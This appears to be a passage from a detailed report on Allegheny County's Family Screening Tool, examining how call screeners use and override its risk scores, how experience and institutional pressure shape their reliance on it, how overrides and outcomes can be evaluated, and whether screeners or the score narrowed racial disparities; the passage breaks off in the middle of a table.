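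A case Hurley followed shows what considering a family's history can add. In November 2016 a preschool teacher reported that a three-year-old had seen a man collapse in her home, apparently from a fatal overdose. The screener, Timothy Byrne, found allegations about the family going back to 2008, none of them substantiated, and the new report fell short of the legal minimum for an investigation. The score was 19. Byrne was sceptical, but he and his supervisor screened the referral in. At first the investigator found food in the house, and the children said they were not worried. Two months later the mother's treatment centre reported three failed drug tests, and the county got a court's permission to remove the children.

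A supporter of the tool can say that staff would otherwise have missed a family in serious trouble. The screener who worried about the county's part in removals could answer that the county helped make the prediction come true by investigating, which led to the removal. Both are right about this case, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often high scores lead to visits that find nothing.

Some staff rejected long-term prediction as a basis for screening, while others were willing to consider it but did not know how. The county has defaults for the highest and lowest scores, but staff had no clear guidance on how much weight to give a score of 16 when the allegation was minor.

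The researchers also showed designs for a new screen to 12 of the staff (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*). Staff liked designs that would help them understand the score, control it or comment on it. They were uncomfortable with some that relied on basic ideas of statistical prediction, such as comparing a family with similar past cases. They therefore object to judging one family by what happened to others, as well as to the outcome the tool predicts. However, screeners also generalise from past cases, as when they recognise a string of calls as a custody dispute.

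### What staff do when they disagree

Most staff said the score played a minor part in their decisions. One screener said it should have no role at all, and another called it little more than a nudge. A supervisor told Cheng and colleagues that, according to the computer, a score of 16 meant they had to assign the family to an investigator, "and we're not doing that". No default applies at 16, so this supervisor was treating the score as a recommendation and rejecting it.

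Staff gave the score more weight when they were unsure. All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said they used it in such cases. One screener found it helpful for reports of a dirty house, where they worried that their own values might distort their judgement. Another followed the tool more when in a hurry. That is only one person's account, but it fits De-Arteaga and colleagues' suggestion that having time to check the records protected screeners from wrong scores.

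Staff found scores between 10 and 14 hard to interpret and generally disregarded them, although a second opinion would be most useful when a referral has no clear answer. One screener said that these "yellow reports", named after their colour on the score bar, exasperated supervisors.

Supervisors also have to consider how their decisions affect investigators. One supervisor screened out a referral with a score of 13 partly to avoid adding to investigators' workload. The supervisor also reported going against their own judgement to send investigators high-risk cases, which the investigators then complained about. Because investigators never see the score, the supervisor could not easily explain why they had received these cases.

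### Pressure to follow the high-risk notice

An analytics team at the department holds monthly meetings that cover how often staff override the high-risk default. Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they did not know whether there was an acceptable rate, but felt they had exceeded it in some months. One supervisor said "someone's watching" to make sure that most high-risk referrals went to an investigator. Another said screeners would ask whether they had to assign a family with a high-risk notice and only a minor allegation. The supervisor would talk through the case with them, aware that nobody wanted the analytics team to accuse them of not using the tool.

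Some staff said this pressure led them to agree with the tool against their own best judgement. The paper gives their number only as "several" and removes the participant labels from its most sensitive quotations, so it is hard to tell how many people felt the pressure or how often they gave in to it.

The screener has looked at the evidence and still believes the family is safe, but recommends an investigation. This is neither anchoring nor automation bias, though records of decisions would look the same if the screener had trusted the score completely. The testimony makes it more plausible that screeners recommended some of the investigations after mistaken flags in 2016 and 2017 out of compliance rather than belief, although it dates from several years later.

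The written justification required for an override adds to the pressure. The tool's designers intended it to make staff reflect and to collect reports of wrong scores, but staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When they got a reply, it was often an explanation of why the score was right, and some staff stopped sending comments. They believed they had become less likely to disagree with the tool.

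The decision records don't clearly confirm that change. Using corrected scores, Cheng and colleagues calculated that staff overrode the first version's flag for 21% of children. That is lower than the rates De-Arteaga and colleagues found and close to the rate for the later version. Depending on whose figures are right, the override rate may have fallen a lot or hardly at all between versions.

People already disagreed before these interviews about how much freedom the default leaves. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks (2018) spent a year reporting on the tool for her book *Automating Inequality* and wrote that a high enough score automatically triggers an investigation. In January 2018 the county called this false, in a reply that its Department of Human Services summarises as correcting "numerous inaccuracies". Eubanks answered that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless a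 supervisor stops it.

That fairly describes the default, though supervisors often overrode it. Eubanks reports that, according to the county, staff screened out 30% of the highest-risk cases. Eubanks took this as a sign that the tool was often wrong, but an override shows only that staff disagreed with it.

Cheng and colleagues say their findings fit the county's position that the tool had not replaced staff discretion. In the cases they watched, screeners freely disputed the scores. But the pressure that Kawakami and colleagues heard about suggests that discretion was hard to use, at least for high-risk referrals.

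### Whether the score changes screeners' minds

One screener said the score had never caused them to change a recommendation. While researchers were observing, the same screener was about to recommend screening out a referral, saw a high score and recommended an investigation instead, saying, "I have to recommend it." The score was not high enough to trigger the high-risk default, so no rule required the change.

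This is the clearest direct evidence that a score without a notice can change a decision, but it is only one decision by one screener. It also gives reason to doubt other screeners who say the score never affects them. It is weaker evidence of anchoring, because "I have to" sounds more like obedience than a changed opinion of the family. Byrne's decision in the overdose case is similar. Hurley attributes it to the score of 19, but if that was a removal score, it would also have triggered the mandatory screen-in flag.

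One supervisor's account comes closer to anchoring. The supervisor said that when a referral seems "iffy" and the score turns out to be high, they become sure that the county should investigate. This could still be a sensible use of the score, since someone who is unsure should give weight to new evidence. It would be anchoring only if the supervisor gave the score more weight than it warranted.

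A better test of whether the score changes screeners' own estimates would use the risk and safety ratings they give each referral. Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that screeners complete these ratings before they run the tool, so a screener who went back and raised one after seeing a high score would show that effect. The screener who switched in front of the researchers changed a recommendation, which can change for other reasons.

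The score could also affect screeners gradually. Kawakami and colleagues report that Eubanks had already found that screeners could often predict the score. Screeners who spend years guessing it may start to see families in terms of the facts the model uses, and their first impressions would then match the score before they had seen it.

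## How experience changes reliance on the score

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* compared Allegheny screeners who had judged referrals for years before the county had a score with screeners who had always worked with one. At the same score, the experienced screeners investigated more families. The newer screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely, but they compensated for scores that were too low about as well as the experienced screeners did.

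### Who counted as experienced

The study covers 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. It excludes cases where staff had no choice about investigating. The researchers sorted the 76 screeners who handled the included referrals into three groups.

| Group | Definition | Screeners | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | At least 300 referrals before the tool's launch and 300 after | 11 | 40.7% |
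| Junior | Started after the launch and handled at least 300 | 16 | 34.1% |
| Temp | Everyone else, including temporary staff hired to help with the caseload | 49 | 25.2% |

"Senior" here refers to experience rather than rank. Senior screeners had worked without a score, had more years in the job and had chosen to stay. They also had more practice with the tool than most junior screeners, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of having learned the work without a score.

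All three groups handled families with similar scores, averaging 13.3 for senior screeners and 13.0 for the other two groups. But supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced screeners. If those cases were also more serious in ways the score doesn't capture, senior screeners would have good reason to investigate more families at the same score. Their decisions would then seem to follow the score less closely because of differences in the referrals rather than in the screeners.

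### Higher rates and a flatter slope

The researchers used a linear probability model, whose coefficients translate directly into percentage points:

P(screen in) = β₀ + β₁*R* + β₂*J* + β₃*JR* + β₄*T* + β₅*TR* + *X* + month + supervisor

*R* is the score shown to the screener. *J* is 1 for a junior screener and *T* is 1 for a temp, so seniors are the baseline. *X* stands for details of the referral, such as the allegations, the ages of the people involved and whether the caller was a mandated reporter. The interaction term *JR* captures any difference in how strongly juniors and seniors respond to the score.

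Each additional point of score raised the chance of a screen-in by 0.78 percentage points for seniors and 1.09 for juniors. Juniors also started from a lower base. If a senior has a 45% chance of screening in a particular referral at a score of 13, the coefficients imply these chances for the same referral at other scores:

| Shown score | Senior | Junior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 30% |
| 13 | 45% (assumed) | 39% |
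| 20 | 50% | 47% |

One sentence in the paper says that junior screeners screen in referrals more often than senior screeners when the score and the referral are the same, but the paper's coefficients imply a lower screen-in rate for junior screeners at every score from 1 to 20.

The gap in screen-in rates is much larger without the adjustments, at about 12 percentage points for a score of 13. Most of the reduction comes from adjusting for the month and the supervisor. Part of the apparent difference between screeners may therefore be a difference between the supervisors who made the final decisions.

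The difference in slope, 0.31 percentage points per point of score, is less certain because it has a standard error of 0.14 and comes from only 27 people. Temps' decisions followed the score about as closely as seniors' did, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that long practice makes people independent of the tool. The researchers suggest that seniors may have relied more on their own judgement while temps used the tool too rarely to depend on it, but they could not test this.

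Timing could also explain the difference in slope between juniors and seniors. The scoring fault lasted until 1 February 2019, more than a year beyond the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. In the heterogeneity study's separate analyses of referrals about Black and white children, decisions followed the shown score more than three times as steeply after the repair as during the fault. Juniors joined after the launch, some perhaps long after, so a larger share of their referrals probably dates from 2019. If the share from after the repair was about 23 percentage points larger for juniors than for seniors, the slopes could differ this much even if both groups behaved identically in each period. The month terms don't correct for this, because they adjust for the general level of screening and not for how strongly decisions follow the score.

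### Three explanations

If the difference in slope is real, newcomers might be deferring to the score, or they might never have learned to interpret a family's records without it because they have always had a summary on the screen. Alternatively, veterans may need less convincing before they send an investigator.

The third explanation accounts well for the veterans' higher screen-in rate but less well for their flatter slope. If veterans had a lower threshold for every kind of referral, a logistic regression should show roughly the same gap in log-odds at every score. When the researchers fitted one, each point of score added 0.048 to the log-odds for veterans and 0.079 for newcomers, so the gap narrowed as scores rose. A lower threshold for only some kinds of referral could produce that pattern. For example, veterans might screen in any report of an untreated illness, even if the family's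 history was clean. That would raise their rate most among low-scoring families, whom newcomers would be more likely to screen out.

Hiding the score from both groups on randomly chosen referrals would help separate the explanations:

- If newcomers were deferring, their decisions would change more than the veterans' would. Those who could read the records would then do about as well as a veteran.
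- If newcomers had never learned to read the records, their decisions without the score would match families' actual risk less well than the veterans' decisions.
- If veterans had a lower threshold, they would still investigate more families. Their additional investigations would also lead to an open case less often, because they would be reaching families at lower risk.

Testing how experience changes reliance on the score would require a trial like the one in *Better Together?*, which made a score available for only some cases, with enough new and experienced staff to compare. The nearest substitute in Allegheny is the scoring fault.

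### Newcomers and wrong scores

If new screeners deferred to the score or could not read the records, they would be expected to be worse at making up for a score that was too low. The heterogeneity study tested this by comparing referrals that showed the same score, some of which should have scored higher. It used 12,981 referrals without a mandatory flag, from December 2016 to July 2018.

| Group | Change in screen-in rate when the score was too low | Change when the score was too high |
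|---|---|---|
| Senior | +13.8 points | −2.0 points |
| Junior | +14.8 points | +1.7 points |
| Temp | +14.0 points | −1.5 points |

The three groups were nearly identical when scores were too low. Seniors may have had a small undetected advantage, but the standard errors make one larger than about four percentage points unlikely. The similarity counts against both explanations that involve a weakness in newcomers, at least for this kind of error. Juniors still closed a larger share of the underestimated referrals than seniors, by about six percentage points, because they closed more referrals of every kind.

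Seniors and juniors may differ more in how they respond to scores that were too high. Seniors were slightly less likely to investigate families whose score was too high than other families with the same shown score, while juniors were slightly more likely to. The pattern was similar among the 1,494 referrals with a flag. In that group, a score that was too high lowered the screen-in rate by 5.2 points for seniors and raised it by 1.7 points for juniors. Seniors may therefore be better at recognising a false alarm, or at persuading a supervisor that it is one, but neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

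When the score was correct, staff were about 11 percentage points less likely to investigate a flagged referral if a junior employee had handled it than if a senior one had. This estimate is on the edge of statistical significance. If the estimate is right, staff overrode these flags more often on juniors' referrals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that newer employees defer more to the score.

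These results don't show that new screeners read records as well as experienced ones do. The known errors often hid child-welfare history, which screeners reported checking on every call, so a difference might have appeared if the errors had affected records they use less. Supervisors may also have caught low scores that new screeners had accepted.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

The researchers had no good measure of which children were actually maltreated, so the steeper slope can't show that newcomers are better at using the tool or that they have stopped using their own judgement. They say their study is about patterns in screeners' decisions, not the quality of those decisions.

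During the fault, a screener who agreed with the score shown was often agreeing with a miscalculation. Even with correct inputs, the model was often wrong, so a screener who always followed it would have made many mistakes. But low agreement does not necessarily show independent judgement, because a screener who decided by tossing a coin would agree with the score only by chance.

Screeners can also agree with the tool without relying on it, as some did before its launch. A new screener who ignored the score but studied each family's history carefully could have the same steep slope as one who did whatever the tool recommended.

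Experienced screeners' weaker agreement with the score is just as ambiguous. The first version of the tool left out the allegation, which screeners had long relied on, so those who kept relying on it would depart from the score more often. They might be noticing a danger the model could not detect, or giving too little weight to a family's long and worrying history.

At a score of 13, the adjusted gap means that senior screeners would send an investigator to about 60 more families in every 1,000 than junior screeners would. Whether the higher rate is better depends on how many of those additional families needed help. Junior screeners may have been missing families who needed it, or senior screeners may have been putting families through an investigation for little benefit.

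### No clear racial difference

The researchers also found no evidence that the relationship between experience and screening depended on the children's race. During the fault, after adjustment for the errors and the details of each referral, juniors screened in referrals about Black children 2.2 percentage points more often than referrals about white children, while seniors screened them in 0.8 points less often. After the repair, juniors screened in referrals about Black children 1.6 points more often, and seniors 1.6 points less often.

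None of these differences is statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. Given the standard errors, the results for the period of the fault are consistent with anything from no difference between the groups to a racial gap about seven points wider among junior screeners. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a large difference than against a modest one.

### What turnover could change

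The results up to mid-2018 partly answer De-Arteaga and colleagues' question about staff hired after the launch. Screeners who have never worked without the tool also seem able to make up for a low score.

Screeners' ability to catch wrong scores could still fade more slowly. The juniors in the study worked in the same office as 11 veterans who handled two fifths of the referrals, and screeners there talked through puzzling cases together. Newcomers may have learned from them what a worrying file looks like. Nobody has tested how well screeners catch wrong scores in an office where everyone learned with the tool. The heterogeneity study recommends training that preserves this kind of knowledge in offices with high staff turnover.

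The public radio station WESA (2022) reported "significant turnover" among the Allegheny agency's frontline staff. Turnover in the county's child-welfare office later fell by more than seven percentage points and was below 15% in the 2024–25 financial year, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025). Allegheny County's *Needs-Based Plan and Budget Public Hearing* page for August 2026 still lists recruiting and keeping staff among the challenges.

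Those figures cover the whole child-welfare workforce, and call screeners may leave at a different rate. If all 11 seniors were still screening calls at the end of 2019 and 15% of those remaining left each year, roughly three or four would be left at the end of 2026. At 22%, which is closer to the earlier rate the plan implies, about two would. The real number could be higher if long-serving staff are less likely to leave, or lower if several have retired or become supervisors.

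There appear to be no published data from 2025 or 2026 on how many current screeners were screening calls before the tool was introduced, or on whether newer staff now follow the score more closely than their predecessors did. Eiermann and colleagues found in 2026 that caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match a score, but their main findings don't separate caseworkers by length of service.

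The county still hires people who are new to the work. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's job notice *County Caseworker 2 (Local Government)* advertises multiple vacancies in Allegheny's call screening unit and accepts applicants with a social welfare degree and no casework experience. The duties still include reviewing all records relevant to a report. Reviewing them before running the tool gives a recruit some practice at judging a family unaided, but a recruit who runs the tool first may get very little.

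## How overrides are judged right or wrong

Nobody can say exactly how often screeners are right to override the tool, because judging an override requires knowing both what happened to the family and what would have happened if staff had followed the tool. County records cover only what happened, and often only part of it.

### The missing outcome

Suppose the referral about the hungry seven-year-old has a high-risk flag, and the supervisor agrees to screen it out. No investigator visits, so the county never finds out whether the family needed services. If nobody calls again, the child may be fine or may still be going hungry. If the county had investigated, it would have a finding, but it would not know what would have happened to the child without the visit.

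The visit can also change the outcome. It might get the mother into treatment, which would make a correct prediction of trouble look like a false alarm. Caseworkers might also report problems that nobody else would have noticed.

Whether an override was right depends on both the outcome if the county investigates (which statisticians write as *Y*¹) and the outcome if it screens the referral out (*Y*⁰). Each family's record contains only one of these outcomes.

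### A hundred flagged referrals

Suppose a county hotline receives 100 referrals with a high-risk flag. Staff investigate 70 and override the flag for the other 30. The county opens a case for 35 of the 70 families it investigates. Within six months, the hotline receives new reports about 12 of the other 30 families. Suppose also that an opened case is the test of whether a family needed an investigation.

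| | Needed an investigation | Did not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Screened out | Unknown | Unknown | 30 |

The only errors anyone can count are the 35 investigations that led to no case. Any number of the 30 overrides could also have been mistakes. If every override was right, staff made the right decision for 65 families and the flag was right about 35. If every override was wrong, staff were right about 35 families and the flag was right about 65.

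The estimate that 15 of the overrides were wrong depends on assuming that the 30 families were like the 70. Staff chose those 30 because they thought an investigation was unnecessary, so the estimate assumes that screeners have no skill at choosing. The 12 new reports don't establish how many overrides were wrong either, because some may be trivial, and some of the 18 families whom nobody reported may have needed help.

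### Four ways to measure a right decision

Researchers have used four outcomes to judge screening decisions, and each misses something.

| Measure | Available for screened-out families | Who determines it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted for service | No | The county's investigator and supervisor | Need in families that nobody visited |
| Re-referral | Yes | Whoever calls the hotline | Harm that nobody reports |
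| Removal | Only if a later report leads to an investigation | A judge, after a case brought by the county | Harm that does not lead to a placement |
| Hospital-treated injury | Yes | Families who seek care and doctors who record the cause | Most neglect, and injuries that nobody treats |

Acceptance for service reflects agency decisions most directly. Until 15 March 2019, the county automatically opened a case for any family whose investigation reached its 60th day. State policy then changed, and such investigations automatically ended without a case. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that the acceptance rate dropped noticeably afterwards. The policy change could therefore have altered whether the same decision to investigate a family counted as right or wrong.

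Re-referral depends less on the agency, but it measures other people's willingness to call the hotline, so a school closure can lower the re-referral rate without making any child safer.

Of the agency's own measures, removal from the home is the closest to serious harm. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes it as the result of safety problems so significant that a judge orders the child out of the home. But removal is also what the score predicts, so using it as the measure favours the tool in any comparison with screeners who were considering something else, such as whether the child was in danger that day.

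Injuries treated in hospital are the most independent measure, and children with high scores have more of them. But most GPS referrals allege neglect, and hunger or truancy rarely puts a child in hospital. Neither Stanford evaluation of the tool used hospital records. A Colorado trial used them, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*.

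An override can also be right regardless of what happens later. *Better Together?*, the report on a Colorado trial, gives the example of a child whose long child-welfare history would probably lead to a high score. Staff should still not investigate if the new allegation doesn't meet the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. If a court removed that child from home a year later, the screen-out would look like a mistake even though the screener had followed the law.

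### What happened after real overrides

The 2023 evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince includes outcomes for families after staff overrode their high-risk notice. It counts each child once per "episode", meaning a referral or a cluster of referrals within 14 days. "Further action" means the county accepted the family for service, reopened a closed case or connected the referral to an open one. The figures below are unadjusted, and the newer model's scores again define the high-risk group in both periods.

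| High-risk group | Investigated, before any tool | Screened out, before any tool | Investigated, later version | Screened out, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 3,505 | 3,399 | 4,185 | 928 |
| Further action | 48.2% | Unknown | 50.7% | Unknown |
| New referral within 180 days | 28.5% | 36.8% | 39.6% | 36.4% |
| Removal within 180 days | 12.4% | 7.1% | 9.3% | 2.8% |

The overrides look good when judged by removals. Courts removed about 26 of the 928 children within six months, well under half the earlier rate for high-risk children whom staff screened out. But the screened-out families were no safer than before, as measured by re-referrals.

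Better choices by staff may explain only part of the fall in removals. The rate also fell, from 2.7% to 1.4%, among screened-out children in the next group down, whose high scores came with no notice. The gap between 2.8% and 9.3% under the later version exists partly because a court is unlikely to remove a child from a family that nobody has investigated.

Counting every child in the high-risk group, whatever staff decided, avoids this last problem. The share removed within six months fell from 9.7% to 8.2%, although the share investigated rose from 51% to 82%. In the next group down, where the share investigated barely changed, removals fell from 5.9% to 4.1%. The two falls are similar in size, so there is no clear sign that the additional investigations raised or lowered removals.

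Overrides of the low-risk notice are easier to check, because they lead to an investigation. Staff investigated 339 of the 1,741 children with this notice, and 16% of those investigations led to further action. Courts removed about nine of the 339 children within six months, compared with about four of the 1,402 whom staff screened out. Screeners may have spotted danger that the tool missed, or the investigations may have led to removals that would not otherwise have happened.

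### Estimating what would happen without an investigation

Researchers can also try to estimate the missing outcomes. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, did this with more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny's hotline. They estimated how likely each family was to be referred again within six months if the call was screened out without an investigation. They could not use removal as the outcome because the county observes it only for families it investigates.

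An ordinary risk model learns from every past case, whatever the county did about it. If investigations helped a certain kind of family, few of those families were reported again, and the model learns that they are low-risk. Staff who relied on it would stop investigating the families who benefit most. The counterfactual model learns only from referrals that staff screened out. In symbols, with *X* for the recorded facts and *T* equal to 1 for an investigation and 0 for a screen-out, it estimates:

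E[*Y*⁰ | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0]

This equation requires three assumptions. Investigating one family must not affect another family's outcome, and every kind of family must have had some chance of a screen-out. The recorded facts must also include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

Testing the model is a further problem, because screened-out families differ from the rest. The researchers used a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts with the model's predictions for all *n* families and corrects them using the screened-out families' actual outcomes:

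Average *Y*⁰ = (1/*n*) Σ [ *s*(*X*) + (1 − *T*)(*Y* − *s*(*X*)) / (1 − *π*(*X*)) ]

Here *s*(*X*) is the predicted chance of a re-referral without an investigation, and *π*(*X*) is the chance that staff investigate. Suppose each of the 100 flagged families has a 30% predicted chance of a re-referral and a 70% chance of an investigation. The model predicts nine re-referrals among the 30 screened-out families, but there were 12. Those 30 families represent all 100, so the three extra re-referrals count as ten. Adding these ten to the 30 re-referrals the model predicts for all 100 families gives an estimate of 40 if staff had screened out everyone.

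In reality the chance of an investigation varies from family to family, and a screened-out family counts for more if staff usually investigate families like it. The method is called doubly robust because the average can be right as long as either the predictions or the estimated chances are right.

The ordinary model seemed better on the usual test, which compares predictions with observed outcomes, but the doubly robust test favoured the counterfactual model. Coston and colleagues also checked both models against later decisions, reasoning that children the county placed outside the home should have been at higher risk than those it screened out. The ordinary model gave more high-risk predictions to the screened-out group than to any other. If the county investigated the half of referrals that the ordinary model ranked riskiest, it would miss nearly half of those that ended in a placement.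 With the counterfactual model, it would catch 73% of them.

These were experimental models. The AFST's removal model is trained only on families the county investigated, so the results don't show that the AFST has the same fault.

The method is also weakest in the cases where it would be most useful for judging overrides, because its data included the type of allegation and the screener's own ratings of risk and danger, but not everything the caller said. If screeners close flagged referrals because of reassuring information from the call, the screened-out families are safer than their records suggest. The method would then underestimate the risk to the families staff investigated and fail to detect that screeners had distinguished between the two groups. Missing outcomes cause similar problems when comparing error rates between racial groups.

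### The first Stanford evaluation

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services hired evaluators before it launched the tool. It requested proposals in December 2015 and awarded a competitive contract to Stanford University in early 2016.

For the 2019 report, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. They counted a screen-in as accurate if the investigation led to further action or if somebody reported the child again within 60 days. A screen-out counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days. They measured workload as the share of children screened in.

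| Measure | Before | After | Adjusted change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate screen-ins | 42.9% | 46.6% | +2.9 (1.0 to 4.8) |
| Accurate screen-outs | 85.0% | 84.3% | −1.2 (−2.5 to 0.1) |
| Workload | 48.2% | 46.2% | −3.1 (−6.5 to 0.4) |

The improvement in screen-ins was about 24 more children a month, out of roughly 800 investigated. About 11 more children a month were screened out and then reported again, although that increase could be due to chance. It was largest among children aged four to six. They no longer automatically got a home visit before being screened out, so the tool may not have caused the increase.

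The definition of accuracy is odd because a re-referral makes a decision to investigate count as accurate but a decision to screen out count as inaccurate. If an investigator visits the seven-year-old's family and finds nothing, and the teacher calls again a month later, the evaluation counts the screen-in as accurate, although the visit may have achieved nothing.

Some of the improvement seems to have faded. In the interrupted time-series analysis, the share of accurate screen-ins jumped by 10.2 points when the tool was fully in use, then fell by about half a point a month. Before the launch, it had been falling by about 0.2 points a month. Compared with a continuation of that earlier trend, the gain had shrunk to about six points by March 2018. But the difference between the two trends is not statistically significant, so the apparent fading may be chance. There was less fading when re-referrals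 were counted over six months instead of 60 days.

The evaluators had expected workload to stay about the same, and they treat the fall as not significant. As with screen-in rates, screeners showed no sign of becoming more alike in accuracy. Among the 11 with enough cases, the share of accurate screen-ins rose for ten, but the rise was significant for only one. The standard deviation between screeners rose slightly, from 2.2 points to 3.1, although the evaluators describe it as a decrease. With so few screeners, neither an increase nor a decrease would be significant.

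The scoring fault lasted throughout the later period, so these results come from a tool that often showed wrong scores. A working tool might have had a larger effect.

### More cases opened after the launch

De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, after the tool launched, the share of investigated referrals accepted for service rose from 14% to 17%, and the share in which the county reopened a closed case rose from 11% to 16%.

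Multiplying these rates by the overall screen-in rates, 63% before and 57% after, shows that the share of all referrals that led to service or a reopened case rose from about 16% to 19%. Staff were therefore finding more such families per call, as well as avoiding unproductive visits. The calculation is needed because staff could raise the original rates just by investigating fewer borderline families, some of whom might have needed help.

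The researchers conclude that the additional investigations of families who merited a flag were at least as warranted as earlier ones at similar risk. Their regression supports this less firmly than the raw rates do. For a family whose score was correctly shown as 18, with a flag, the regression terms for the tool's launch add up to about −0.2 in log-odds, so the chance of service or a reopened case hardly changed. That chance rose mainly for families whose scores were too low, and it is hard to credit the tool with identifying them.

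The 60-day rule was the same in both periods, so it doesn't explain the rise. But around the time of the launch, the county introduced a "one caseworker" model in all its offices, which could have changed how readily staff opened cases.

### The second Stanford evaluation

The 2023 evaluation followed children for 180 days and added a comparison with CPS referrals, which the county must investigate regardless of the tool's score. If an outcome changed as much for CPS referrals as for GPS referrals, the tool probably wasn't the main cause. The changes below are adjusted for differences between the two periods.

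| Outcome after an investigation | GPS referrals | CPS referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Further action | Down 8 points, or 20% | Down 3.8 points, or 18% |
| Removal within 180 days | Down 2.7 points, or 33% | Down 1.5 points, or 33% |
| Any new episode within 180 days | Down 1.2 points | No significant fall |
| New episode that staff screened in | Up 3.8 points | Up by nearly the same amount |

The first two rows are weak evidence that the tool helped, because both outcomes fell by about the same proportion where screeners had no discretion. In its summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services links the fall in removals to better screening decisions and says the fall for CPS referrals was smaller and not significant. But the p-value it gives for CPS referrals, 0.801, comes from the unadjusted figures, in which the CPS removal rate rose slightly, from 4.2% to 4.3%.

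The fall in new episodes is better evidence for the tool, since CPS referrals had no such fall. But the fall depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. Without adjustment, the share of investigated GPS children with a new episode rose from 23% to 30%. Among screened-out children, new episodes fell by 1.4 points with adjustment and also fell without it.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince take the last row as a sign of accuracy, because the families whom staff had investigated were more likely to need another investigation later. But the tool also influenced the later decision about whether to investigate. A family with a high-risk notice in March will often have another in June, and the same default then applies. The county had also begun to investigate most new reports about families with open cases, so any investigation that opened a case would make a later one more likely.

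The overall share of GPS children screened in rose by about two percentage points. The evaluators conclude that the tool and the changes made alongside it together modestly improved a range of outcomes. Unlike the first evaluation, the second did not test whether screeners had become more consistent.

### What screeners find out

Screeners have much less to learn from than researchers, who can at least compare thousands of decisions. Screeners usually hear what happened to a family only after a death or near-death.

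Those rare cases are also misleading as feedback. Screeners hear about a death after a screen-out, but they never learn which overrides spared a family a needless visit. A screener who learned only from such deaths would conclude that overriding a high-risk notice is dangerous and that investigating is always safe. But a screener who wrongly dismisses referrals as custody disputes could do so for years without finding out.

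The missing feedback also makes it harder for screeners to learn when to trust the tool. A screener who overrides a score of 19 and never hears about the family again cannot tell whether the score or the override was wrong. According to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, the tool's design did not match staff's ideas of what makes a decision with the tool good and how to measure that.

Screeners would learn more from outcomes grouped by the reason for the override than from hearing how each case ended, because they would still see only one outcome per family. The county already requires a written reason for every override of the high-risk notice and keeps records of later referrals. It could compare, say, overrides that staff explained by a custody dispute with those they explained by an absent parent. If half the families in one group later had a new report with a serious allegation,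 and hardly any in the other did, screeners would have some evidence about which of their reasons to trust.

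## Whether screeners or the score reduced racial disparities

About 13.5% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but roughly half of its hotline referrals involve a Black child, and staff investigate those referrals more often than referrals about white children. Researchers disagree about what has limited this gap. Cheng and colleagues credit the screeners, whose decisions were less unequal than decisions based on the score alone would have been. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool, because the gap narrowed after the county introduced it.

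These findings don't necessarily conflict, because they rest on different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the score with a hypothetical county that made decisions by the score alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the score with staff who didn't. Both can be right if the racial gap was larger before staff had the score than it is now, and would be larger still under full automation.

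### Staff with the score against the score alone

Cheng and colleagues applied a hypothetical rule to the corrected scores of children referred between August 2016 and May 2018. The rule would have investigated every referral with a score of 15 or more and closed the rest. They chose 15 because the tool's display labelled scores at or above it as high risk, and because the rule would have investigated about as many children as staff did. It would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff actually screened in 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of nine points.

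A cut-off of 15 gives nearly the largest racial gap of any cut-off between 10 and 20. But the gap in staff decisions was smaller than the gap under the rule at every cut-off in that range.

In April 2022 the county told the researchers that their data included duplicate identity numbers for some children, and gave them a better way to exclude families with open cases. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work on the new data, which had 35,697 records of children after the launch instead of 51,750. The rule would have screened in 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff screened in 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

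The new data made the comparison less even, because the rule would have investigated 58% of all children, while staff investigated only about 47% of the Black and white children. A stricter rule that investigated only children whose scores merited a mandatory flag would have narrowed the gap to 11.7 points (32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children), which is still larger than the gap in staff decisions.

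De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2022 paper by choosing a cut-off that matched the share of referrals staff screened in. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 66% of referrals involving a Black child and 51% of all others. Staff actually investigated 62% and 53%, respectively. The analysis used the scores that screeners saw, including the wrong ones, and still found a smaller racial gap in staff decisions.

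At first, the smaller gap seemed to come with lower accuracy. Cheng and colleagues counted a screen-in as accurate if a court removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a screen-out as accurate if neither happened. By that measure, the rule was accurate for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. On the new data, staff did better than the rule, at 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the figures show which is more accurate.

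### How overrides narrowed the gap

Cheng and colleagues report that staff went against the rule and screened out 22.3% of Black children and 17.6% of white children. These are shares of all children of each race, and more Black children had high scores to begin with, so the difference does not by itself show that screeners spotted Black families whom the tool had scored too high and corrected for it.

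Dividing by the number of children in each score range gives a different picture. These rates come from the figures in the original paper:

| Corrected score | Black children screened in | White children screened in |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | 68% | 65% |
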